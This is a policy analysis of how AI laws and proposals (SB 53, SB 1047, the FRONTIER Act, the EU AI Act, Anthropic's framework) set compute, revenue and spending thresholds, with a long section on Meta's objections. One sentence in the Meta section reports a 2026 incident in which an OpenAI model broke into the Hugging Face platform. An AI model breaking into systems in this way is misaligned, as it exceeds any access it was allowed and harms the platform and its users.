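The largest publicly known training runs are smaller than the trend predicted. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok-3 would have put the largest run above 4 × 10^27 by mid-2026, about eight times the size of Grok 4, the largest that Epoch AI knew of. Developers disclose little, so larger runs may exist. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that the big companies have instead been spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a long run. Grok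 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model and still wasn't markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

Chip supply may also slow the growth of the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The largest runs can grow faster than that only by using a bigger share of all chips or by lasting longer, so the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 may be too high.

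Even accurate forecasts would not show how many companies would be regulated. Kumar and Manning point out that EU rules wouldn't apply to models available only elsewhere, such as in China, but might apply to companies that modify other developers' models. Under laws that sort developers into tiers, a company's fifth model above 10^26 would add to the reports it must write but not to the number of companies covered.

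### A fixed number or a relative one

If a statute specifies the compute cutoff, usually only the legislature can change it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an agency's definition generally can't override a statutory one. However, Congress can set a broad definition and let an agency issue and update a more technical one.

A fixed number is easy for a startup to plan around, because a developer at 10^24 can estimate when coverage will begin. Bommasani and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it gives developers time to prepare, but they also want a way to update both the number and what it measures. Public comments on their draft showed a consensus that thresholds can't stay static. Industry sent at least a quarter of the more than 60 submissions, though the summary doesn't identify the companies or which of them raised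 the point.

Kumar and Manning examine a "frontier-connected" threshold, which moves with the largest model. For example, a regulator could identify the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. If Grok 4 were the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under this approach, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028, with 90% intervals ranging from 6 to 35.

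Such a formula leaves officials little discretion, but it gives the developer with the largest run some control over whether others are covered. A run of 5 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26, and new models between the old and new thresholds would escape coverage from the next quarter. The startup at 10^24 would cross the threshold only if its runs grew faster than the frontier, and the date would depend on the size of its rivals' unpublished training runs. The regulator would also have to know the size of those runs, and outside estimates are often off by a factor of two.

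Kumar and Manning say that whether a relative threshold is better than a fixed number depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its distance to the frontier. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when a larger one appears. A relative threshold makes more sense for risks where defences improve along with the best models.

### Powers to change the number

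An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators struck that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature every year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. It can suggest a different threshold or definition, but only legislators can make the change by passing a bill, which gives startups nearly as much certainty as a fixed threshold would.

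The committee doesn't say who objected to the attorney general's power. It lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of the bill, and TechNet and two other business groups as opposed unless it is amended. It adds that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

Two federal bills also left the decision to Congress. Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, the Commerce Secretary would have recommended any changes at least every two years, based on what models can do. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill, under which the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

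Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, calls this rulemaking authority "narrow". The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

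The bill lists algorithmic efficiency among the factors to weigh, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower the compute cutoff, which only Congress could do. At the central rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls about sevenfold in two years. The official's inability to lower the cutoff benefits growing startups that are still below it. Companies just above a threshold also benefit, because they could press for an increase during the public comment period without risking a decrease by the official.

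The reviews would also need staff, and an understaffed office would probably leave the cutoffs unchanged. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill assigns nearly all of its duties to the Under Secretary but has no section establishing the office. An earlier draft bill authorized $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts.

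EU officials have more room because they can move the AI Act's threshold in either direction and, as Ansari notes, the Act has no automatic formula for doing so. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, under its power to include models smaller than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A startup in the EU therefore can't be sure that staying under the threshold will keep it out of the stricter tier.

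Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least annually, with input from industry, academia, government and civil society. It doesn't say whether the agency could change the numbers itself, or in which direction. It says agency rulemaking could help keep implementation guidance current, and it calls for procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against "overbroad discretion". In the revenue and spending test, the revenue figure is adjusted for inflation, but the framework gives no formula for adjusting the compute cutoff.

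If the agency could lower the cutoff, a developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^24 FLOP might have to revisit its plans every year. The financial test would still exclude most startups, whatever the compute cutoff. A lower cutoff could bring in developers that already meet the financial test but have no model above 10^25 FLOP, since only the compute cutoff excludes them.

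## Meta's opposition to compute thresholds

Anthropic and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want different compute cutoffs and rules for changing them, while Meta has argued that training compute is the wrong thing to measure. While preparing a report for President Biden on models with widely available weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, asked whether the threshold of 10^26 operations in his executive order was useful for the long term. In a March 2024 comment, Meta answered that compute "is not a useful proxy for risk over time" (Meta, 2024).

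That answer, one paragraph in a comment of nearly 50 pages, is Meta's clearest attack on compute thresholds themselves. Most of its other objections concern what covered developers would have to do. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener about SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed three months later. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes passages in which Sherman complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill contemplated, and that the bill would close off an important way for startups to compete. Each of these complaints would apply equally to a bill that used a different test to decide which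 developers it covered.

Meta's March 2025 submission on the White House AI Action Plan was mostly about open models and China. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta opposed export controls on open models, arguing that the controls would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard on which the world builds. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds that Meta asked the government to use open models in federal agencies and resist pressure to restrict them, and complained that differing state rules raise compliance costs. These requests are relevant to coverage only because Meta wanted open models to remain unrestricted.

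Meta again objected to duties in Europe. In July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that Meta would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025). The Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to Meta whether or not it signs.

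### Whether compute tracks risk

Meta told NTIA that compute doesn't correlate with a model's ability to cause outcomes "that would pose a significant risk beyond existing technology". The comparison with existing technology matters because Meta argues elsewhere in the comment that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools or closed models.

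Meta uses phishing as an example. Criminals wrote deceptive emails long before language models existed, and an email does harm only if the recipient acts on it. Language models are also good at detecting such emails. Meta concludes that governments should rely on defences such as multifactor authentication, which work no matter how the attacker wrote the message, instead of restricting access to models. On this view, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP might add almost no risk if criminals already have equally good tools.

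Phishing is a favourable case for Meta's argument because the older method already works well. The argument is weaker where expertise is scarce, as with biological weapons, since a capable model might give people something they couldn't easily get before. Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose five developers in turn release open models, each slightly better than the last at helping with cyberattacks. Each release adds little to what attackers already had, so a regulator who looked only at marginal risk might never object, even if the fifth model were far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

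Meta's paragraph cites no data on the correlation, and its claim seems too strong, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A threshold used as a first filter also doesn't have to predict harm.

Meta's own testing practices suggest that it needs some filter like this. The company says that more than 350 people took part in red-teaming Llama 2 (trying to make the model misbehave), that red-teaming is costly, and that it shouldn't necessarily be mandatory for all foundation models. If a test is too expensive to run on every model, a developer needs a cheaper way to choose which models to test. Size is one obvious criterion, and Meta seems to have used it informally when it hired outside experts on chemical and biological risks to prepare for releasing large foundation models.

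### Whether a threshold goes out of date

Meta also argued that smaller models with further training could pose the same risks with much less compute, and that "scaling laws and the decreasing costs of compute" suggested developers would, over time, need far less compute than the order's threshold.

This conflates two trends that have opposite effects. Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10^26 operations, but only better training methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, so only they support Meta's prediction. That prediction came true within about a year, when DeepSeek's R1 joined the frontier with training compute well below 10^25 operations.

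The best reply to Meta is that governments can change the threshold. NTIA noted in its question that the executive order let the Commerce Secretary do so, and Meta doesn't discuss that power in its answer. If dangerous models need less compute than regulators thought, the natural response is to lower the threshold or add a second test for the models it misses. Lowering it to 10^25 would have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released four months after its comment. So Meta's premise supports a stricter rule at least as well as it supports abandoning compute thresholds.

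Other opponents of SB 1047 made a related argument not found in Meta's comment. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. In a coalition letter from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), opponents objected that a company above that threshold would remain regulated, while a competitor could train a model six months later at lower cost and avoid regulation.

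At the rates in the previous section, each year chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar and training methods cut the compute needed 2.7-fold, so the cost of matching a given model falls about fourfold a year, or by half every six months. A competitor could match a $150 million model for about $75 million half a year later. The objection to a dollar cutoff therefore holds for models that cost between $100 million and $200 million. It is weaker against a cutoff in FLOP, because cheaper chips don't affect the count, and the compute needed would fall only about 1.6-fold over the same six months.

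### Weights that nobody can recall

In its comment, Meta acknowledges the main difficulty with open models. It says that a developer can't patch an open model the way it would patch ordinary software, and that Meta knows of no technique for regaining control of published weights that a determined and well-resourced actor couldn't defeat.

The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta and IBM founded, raised this objection to SB 1047 in an open letter. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that the group argued companies have little or no control over a model once someone has downloaded it, and that the bill would penalize them for opening their models. Sherman's phrase about unrealistic obligations suggests a similar concern, but the fuller argument comes from the Alliance, which had more than 80 members by March 2024.

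A compute threshold treats open and closed models alike, so this argument is about the duties a law imposes, and its strength depends on the duty. No developer can shut down copies that run on other people's machines, and a law requiring that would amount to a ban on releasing weights. But a developer can test a model before release, and Meta says it concentrates on assessment at that stage because released models can't be recalled. The same fact could justify requiring the assessment by law. SB 1047 would have required developers to set up governance programs before training began, which might be burdensome but doesn't depend on control after release. Developers of open models can also publish the frameworks and file the incident reports in SB 53, although they will hear about fewer incidents.

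A stronger version of the argument concerns incentives. A company that publishes its model's weights has to get everything right before release, because it can't correct mistakes afterward as a company with a closed model can. The same duty can therefore be harder for the open developer to meet, and it may respond by not publishing. Wiener replied to Sherman that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". Even if both statements are true, a startup the law doesn't cover would still be worse off if Meta stopped releasing the models that the startup builds on.

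In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's ranking member, warned that companies might decline to release models in California. She noted that Meta had recently kept its advanced multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, out of Europe. An incident in 2026 gives some idea of what users would lose. When an OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the platform had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to a report carried by WDEZ. This is only one case, and attackers can download the same weights, but it is some evidence against assuming that every open release only adds risk.

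Meta also writes in its comment that all developers, open or closed, should assume that bad actors may obtain their weights, and should act accordingly. This is in tension with a special exemption for open weights, because it implies that both kinds of developer should take similar precautions before release.

### What Meta wanted instead

Meta's long-term proposal in 2024 was closer to a capability trigger than to a compute cutoff. Meta asked the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to standardize AI evaluations and threat models, which describe who might misuse a system and how. Once everyone measured risks the same way, Meta said, "standard thresholds can be set against those evaluations".

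In the meantime, Meta wanted very little binding law. It said that requiring particular benchmarks was premature, because researchers didn't agree on how to measure certain risks and the wrong metrics would soon be obsolete. It recommended that the government work on voluntary commitments and technical standards "rather than look to implement hard law at this time". It did support bipartisan federal legislation centred on developing common standards. So when Sherman objected three months later that SB 1047 relied on standards that didn't exist, he was applying a position Meta already held. The difficulty with this position is that Meta rejected compute, which was measurable in 2024, while preferring evaluations that weren't yet ready to be used for any decision.

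Meta also wrote that policy should focus on "allocating responsibility across the value chain", with most attention to the end use. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that a startup built by further training Llama, a compute threshold might cover Meta but would not cover the startup or the hospital. A rule based on use would start with the startup and the hospital, because they chose to apply the model to patients. This makes sense for risks like misdiagnosis, which come from a particular application. It does much less about someone who downloads the weights to plan an attack, since that person won't register as a deployer or follow an acceptable-use policy. It would also shift compliance work from one very large company to many small ones, which is hard to reconcile with Sherman's concern for startups.

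NTIA accepted part of Meta's proposal. It recommended that the government collect evidence on open models, including how their capabilities differ from those of closed ones, and compare that evidence with specified thresholds to decide when its approach should change. Like Meta's proposal, this would measure the gap between open and closed models. But NTIA also anticipates that the government might one day restrict open weights, whereas Meta asked it to minimize restrictions on them.

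### Which rules would have covered Meta

Critics often suspect that Meta's arguments follow its interests. One way to test this is to work out how each rule would have affected Meta when it took each position. The table uses the largest Meta model with a public figure or estimate for training compute. The Llama 2 figure comes from the usual formula for training compute, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens.

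| Date | Meta's largest model | EU line (10^25) | American lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024: comment to NTIA | Llama 2 70B, 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | Below | Below Biden's 10^26 |
| June–July 2024: letter on SB 1047, then release of Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Above, but duties not yet in effect | Below Biden's 10^26; probably below SB 1047's $100 million |
| July 2025: refusal to sign the EU code | Llama 4 Behemoth (in training), 5.2 × 10^25 | Above, with duties about to begin | Biden's order revoked; SB 53 not yet law |
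| January 2026: SB 53 takes effect | Same, on public estimates | Above | Below SB 53's 10^26 |
| April 2026: launch of Muse Spark | Muse Spark, compute uncertain | Probably above | Uncertain |

The SB 1047 entry uses the earlier estimate, based on DeepSeek's figures, that 10^25 operations cost about $16 million. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $61 million to train, though a less efficient run would have cost more. The EU's AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. Llama 3.1 405B was one of those models, so exceeding the EU threshold didn't create an immediate deadline for Meta.

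When Meta attacked the 10^26 threshold, its largest released model had been trained with less than a hundredth of that much compute. Four months later, the threshold also excluded Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* described as the most powerful open-weight model anyone had released. Meta said it preferred tests of dangerous capability, which might well have covered that model. If Meta had cared only about avoiding regulation in 2024, it would have had good reason to defend the 10^26 threshold.

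But Meta also had to consider its next models. At the frontier's usual fivefold yearly growth, a developer at 3.8 × 10^25 in July 2024 would pass 10^26 about seven months later, so Meta could reasonably have expected in 2024 that American rules would soon cover it. It took longer than that, since Behemoth was still at about half of 10^26 in mid-2025.

Whether these rules apply to Meta depends almost entirely on compute. Its revenue was more than $160 billion in 2024, over 300 times the threshold in SB 53. If a rule covers only developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a total revenue threshold, a startup can be exempt by staying below either one, but Meta can be exempt only by staying below the compute threshold. A test of AI revenue alone might exempt Meta. The Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* reports that the company began selling access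 to Muse Spark only in July 2026. However, Anthropic's framework treats research spending as an alternative to AI revenue, and Meta has spent billions on rebuilding its AI organization.

Meta also had a commercial interest in limiting regulation of open releases. When it released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg said that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data-center designs, because suppliers standardized on them, and that he expected open models to help the company similarly. Meta wasn't selling access to its models at the time, so it gave up little revenue by publishing them. Rules that made publication riskier would have hurt it more than OpenAI, which sold access to closed models. This fits Meta's emphasis in 2024, when it devoted a letter to duties on open-source providers and only a paragraph to compute.

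None of this makes the arguments wrong. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the aim of responsible development but wanted SB 1047 changed so that it wouldn't harm the open-source community. None of the three was training models on Meta's scale, though Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. The California report criticized compute thresholds a little over a year before Meta's latest campaign, and that criticism came from academics who had no model to protect. I would give self-interest more weight in explaining Meta's proposed alternative than in explaining its opposition to compute thresholds.

 

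Waiting for agreed standards would have left Meta with no binding duties until they were ready, and its comment included no deadline for them.

### Muse Spark and the return to open weights

Meta's release policy has changed twice since 2024. In 2025 Zuckerberg indicated that Meta might no longer release its most advanced models openly by default, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Meta cited safety concerns when it declined to release the weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

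In August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. It also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) specifies that Meta promised to open "a version" of that model within weeks.

Withholding Muse Spark was consistent with Meta's 2024 comment to NTIA, in which Meta said that some models shouldn't be open and that publishing a very expensive model might not make business sense. The comment listed models Meta had already held back, including Audiobox, an audio generator that could help people impersonate voices. But the decision weakens Meta's 2024 claim that open models are generally safer because more people can examine them. If Meta withheld Muse Spark for safety reasons, it judged this benefit too small in at least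 one case.

The reasons Meta gives for light regulation have changed more than its requests have. In 2024 it argued mainly that compute was a bad proxy and that nobody had agreed on good tests. By March 2025 its main theme was competition with China, and Platformer found that the word "safety" didn't appear in its submission. Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026 keeps that theme and adds a warning about a handful of companies controlling powerful AI. He asks Washington to remove "the hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete". Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* quotes him as preferring close collaboration between laboratories and government to "a rigid process and review timeline". Such collaboration would suit Meta whether its models were open or closed.

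Some critics called the essay self-serving, but one of them, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI.

Meta's stance on the newer bills is harder to establish than its stance on SB 1047. Trade groups opposed SB 53 or asked for amendments, but their positions aren't evidence of Meta's. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* names Google and OpenAI as the companies at odds with Anthropic over a Massachusetts proposal for frequent outside evaluations, which doesn't establish Meta's position either. Meta's complaint about differing state rules suggests that it would welcome the FRONTIER Act's preemption of state laws. The complaint doesn't indicate what Meta thinks of the bill's 10^26 cutoff, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act also use.

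Whether those cutoffs now cover Meta depends on Muse Spark and whatever Meta is training next. If Meta's training compute had grown at the frontier's usual pace from Behemoth's 5.2 × 10^25 operations in June 2025, Muse Spark would have taken about 2 × 10^26, but it may have taken much less. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta presents Muse Spark as proof of a new design that it plans to use for larger models. SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts training a model above the cutoff, so one of those larger models could bring Meta into the heavier tier before anyone outside the company has used it.

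Muse Glimmer is unlikely to cross a compute threshold by itself. Meta trained it by distillation from Muse Spark, and the compute used to train Spark counts toward Spark's total. Glimmer is therefore a good example of the smaller models that Meta told NTIA a compute threshold would overlook. In 2026 Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

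## Revenue and spending tests

Meta's total revenue is so far above every figure in these laws that only a compute threshold could exempt it. For a younger developer, a revenue or spending test often determines whether the law applies. These tests measure a company's ability to pay for things such as risk assessments and outside evaluators, not how dangerous its models are. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer earned $5 million or $5 billion last year.

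Legislators add money tests mainly to spare startups. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told a hearing in September 2025 that he didn't want to place the same obligations on startups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Money tests are also easy to apply, because a developer can read its revenue off its accounts but has to test a model to learn what it can do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to define frontier AI by performance, but they accept that rough proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

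In 2024, an amendment to Wiener's SB 1047, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, limited the bill to models above 10^26 operations whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. This test depended on the model's computing cost, not the company's revenue. If a startup with no customers raised $300 million and spent $150 million of it on one training run above 10^26 operations, SB 1047 would have covered its model. Under a revenue test, the same startup would avoid the heavier duties until it had enough sales.

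### Anthropic's 2025 examples and 2026 rule

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 7, 2025) proposed disclosure duties for only the largest developers. It suggested identifying them by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. It gave figures only for annual revenue (about $100 million) and annual research and development (R&D) or capital spending (about $1 billion), which it described as examples Anthropic had discussed internally. Anthropic asked startups for their views on the right thresholds.

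Anthropic didn't explain how the pieces fitted together. The "or" could mean that a company passing either money test is covered, or that lawmakers should pick one of the two. In June 2026 the company proposed a complete rule. A developer is covered if it meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 training FLOP.
- It earns more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation, *or* spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

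| | July 2025 examples | June 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | No figure | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue | About $100 million a year, of any kind | More than $500 million a year, from AI only |
| Spending | About $1 billion a year on R&D or capital | More than $1 billion a year on AI R&D |
| How the tests combine | Unclear | Compute *and* (revenue *or* spending) |

A company can meet the financial test through either revenue or spending, so the rule can cover a laboratory that spends billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything. A company must also have trained a large model, which excludes one with $2 billion in AI revenue that builds its products on other developers' models. If that condition did not apply to the spending test, the rule would also cover a chip designer that spent $1 billion on AI research and never trained a large model.

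The spending threshold is high compared with the compute cutoff. At the earlier estimate of $16 million for a run of 10^25 operations, $1 billion would pay for about 60 such runs, or six runs of 10^26. A laboratory that spends that much on general-purpose models will almost certainly exceed either cutoff. The compute cutoff therefore matters mainly for companies that qualify through revenue. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 mainly adds companies that sell a lot of AI and train mid-sized models.

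Anthropic proposes adjusting only the revenue threshold for inflation. At 3% annual inflation, that threshold would rise from $500 million to about $670 million in ten years, while the spending threshold would stay at $1 billion and gradually become easier to meet.

The 2026 rule also has only one tier, so a developer that does not meet its financial threshold has no duties under it, however large its model is.

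### How California's figure rose from $100 million to $500 million

Before its July 16, 2025 hearing in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. For that hearing, held nine days after Anthropic published its examples, Wiener agreed to also require gross revenues above $100 million in the preceding calendar year. The committee said Anthropic had recently mentioned that figure.

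The committee adopted the revenue test from Anthropic's example but left out the alternative test of R&D or capital spending, so the bill would not have covered a laboratory with no sales. The committee presented the revenue test as a response to doubts in the California report about relying on compute, which is a little odd because the same report advises against general tests of company size.

Assembly floor amendments had raised the figure to $500 million by September 2, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The September amendments also created the lighter tier. The table shows what each version meant for a developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

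| Gross revenue in the preceding year | Bill before July 16 | After the July amendment | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | All duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| Above $100 million, up to $500 million | All duties | All duties | Lighter duties |
| Above $500 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The September changes therefore helped developers in the middle row and slightly burdened those in the top row. They also weakened the duties themselves, for example by dropping the independent audits that would have started in 2030.

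It is harder to find out who wanted the higher figure of $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, but doesn't name a company or group that asked for it. According to CalMatters, Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, testified that the last amendments came from negotiations with Governor Newsom's administration and other stakeholders. He didn't attribute the figure to anyone either.

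The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued in a joint letter to the committee that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They objected to leaving out developers that earn less than $500 million, since small companies could build risky models too. They wrote after the revenue threshold was raised, so one of them could have asked for a higher figure earlier. But their argument implies removing the revenue test, which would have extended the heavier duties to more developers.

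In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies but didn't ask for a particular figure. At the hearing, Assembly member Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms hadn't taken a position on the bill, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. The committee's documents identify Anthropic as the source of the $100 million figure but give no source for the $500 million figure.

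Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Nine months later, Anthropic set a $500 million revenue threshold in its own framework, but counted only revenue from AI.

### What counts as revenue and spending

SB 53 counts gross revenue from every source, which companies already total for their accounts and outsiders can often check. "AI-derived revenue" isn't a standard accounting category, and Anthropic doesn't define it. Chatbot subscriptions clearly count, but bundled products are harder to classify. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to its office programs and raises the yearly price from $280 to $300. With 20 million subscribers, it earns $6 billion a year. If only the price increase counts, its AI revenue is $400 million and it falls below the threshold. If the rule allocates revenue by use and customers use the assistant for a tenth of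 their work, the figure is $600 million and it exceeds the threshold. Advertising is harder still, because AI models may choose every advertisement a company sells even though its customers never pay for AI.

Sales through partners raise a problem for both rules. If customers pay a cloud platform $600 million for access to a model and the platform keeps 20%, the developer's revenue is either $600 million or $480 million, depending on how it accounts for the platform's share.

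Anthropic wants penalties to rise with a company's global annual revenue. A conglomerate with small AI sales might escape coverage, but if its research spending brought it under the rule, its fines would reflect the revenue of the whole business.

#### Affiliates and parent companies

The July version of SB 53 counted the revenue of "the person" that trained the model. A large group could have avoided the revenue test by training models in a subsidiary with no sales. The final law's affiliate rule closes that gap.

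Anthropic's rule doesn't mention affiliates. Suppose a corporate group puts model training in one company, which spends $900 million a year on research, and sales in another, which earns $5 billion from AI. If the rule applies to each company separately, it covers neither. The first uses enough compute but spends too little and has no revenue, and the second has enough revenue but doesn't develop models. A court or agency might well treat them as one developer, but a bill would be clearer if it explicitly counted affiliates together.

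*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) addresses the worry that companies will split their spending across legal entities to stay below a threshold. It points out that American law already has methods for looking past corporate boundaries, such as the common-control tests in banking regulation. It also argues that evasion would be obvious because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier. That seems right for a parent and its subsidiaries. But if control decides who is an affiliate, a large minority investor's revenue stays out of the total even if that investor pays for most of the training.

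#### Which year counts

SB 53 measures revenue over the preceding calendar year, which delays a company's move into the stricter tier, and AI companies can grow fast enough for that delay to matter. A laboratory that makes its first sale in March 2027 and then earns $300 million a month would take in $3 billion by the end of December, but would stay in the lighter tier until January 2028.

Anthropic refers to annual revenue and yearly spending but does not specify whether it means a calendar year, a financial year or the latest twelve months. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending would cover a new laboratory before it finished its first large model, but a regulator would have to rely on the laboratory's own plans.

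The period over which spending is measured can matter as much as the amount. A developer that spends $900 million a year never meets Anthropic's test, but over three years it spends $2.7 billion, well above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over 36 months for large developers.

#### What counts as research spending

A developer's largest research cost is often computing, and how it pays for computing can decide whether it is covered. A laboratory might spend $2 billion in a year, with $1.5 billion going to chips and $500 million to salaries, data and electricity. But if its accounts spread the cost of the chips over five years, its yearly research expense is only $800 million, below Anthropic's threshold. If it rented similar chips instead, the full rental cost would count as an expense each year. Anthropic's 2025 examples avoided this problem by including capital spending, which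 its 2026 rule leaves out.

Many companies also use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so a regulator applying a spending test would have to decide how to divide the cost. It would also have to decide whether to count safety research. Counting it makes the total easier to calculate, but gives a developer just below the threshold a small reason to do less safety research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the fullest definition, which would count any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data so that they can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. This includes failed training runs, because the definition depends on the developer's intent. It excludes research on narrow systems such as fraud detectors, and leaves open how to treat chips that a company buys outright or uses for several purposes.

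### Developers that slip through

Each of the four hypothetical developers below has at least one feature that a revenue or spending test handles badly. The industrial group in the third row has $40 billion a year in sales unrelated to AI.

| Developer | Largest model | AI revenue | AI research spending | Anthropic's 2026 rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded laboratory with no product | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | None | $2 billion | Covered | Lighter duties |
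| Small team with cheap training | 1.2 × 10^26 | $80 million | $400 million | Not covered | Lighter duties |
| Research subsidiary of an industrial group | 1.2 × 10^26 | None | $600 million | Not covered | Heavier duties |
| Seller of AI services with a mid-sized model | 3 × 10^25 | $900 million | $400 million | Covered | Not covered |

The clearest gap in SB 53 is that a well-funded laboratory with too little revenue to count as a large developer has only the lighter duties, even if it is training one of the world's most capable models and using it internally. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because its large tier also requires revenue. Anthropic's proposal closes it by covering developers that meet either a revenue test or a spending test. Few companies would deliberately stay small to exploit the gap, though, because they would give up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid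 a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

SB 53 would at least impose the lighter duties on the small team, while Anthropic's framework would impose none, even though the team's model took twelve times as much compute as the cutoff. Such teams will probably become more common. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as estimated earlier, matching a model that costs $400 million to train today would cost about $100 million a year from now. A fixed spending threshold would then exempt developers of increasingly capable models.

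Because California's rule counts total revenue, an industrial group's sales of cars or chemicals can put its AI subsidiary in the heavier tier. This is reasonable if the purpose is to find companies that can afford to comply, since the parent can pay. Anthropic's proposal would instead treat the subsidiary like a startup.

Legislators knew that a revenue test would miss some dangerous developers. At the September hearing, Dixon asked about bad actors below $500 million who would be "under the radar". Wiener answered that the state could put more duties on startups, but that they have fewer resources than large companies, so the bill had to strike a balance. The July version had dealt with the problem more directly. If the attorney general found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the legislature a proposal for managing it, though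 he could not extend the bill to those developers himself.

### Regulating the company or the model

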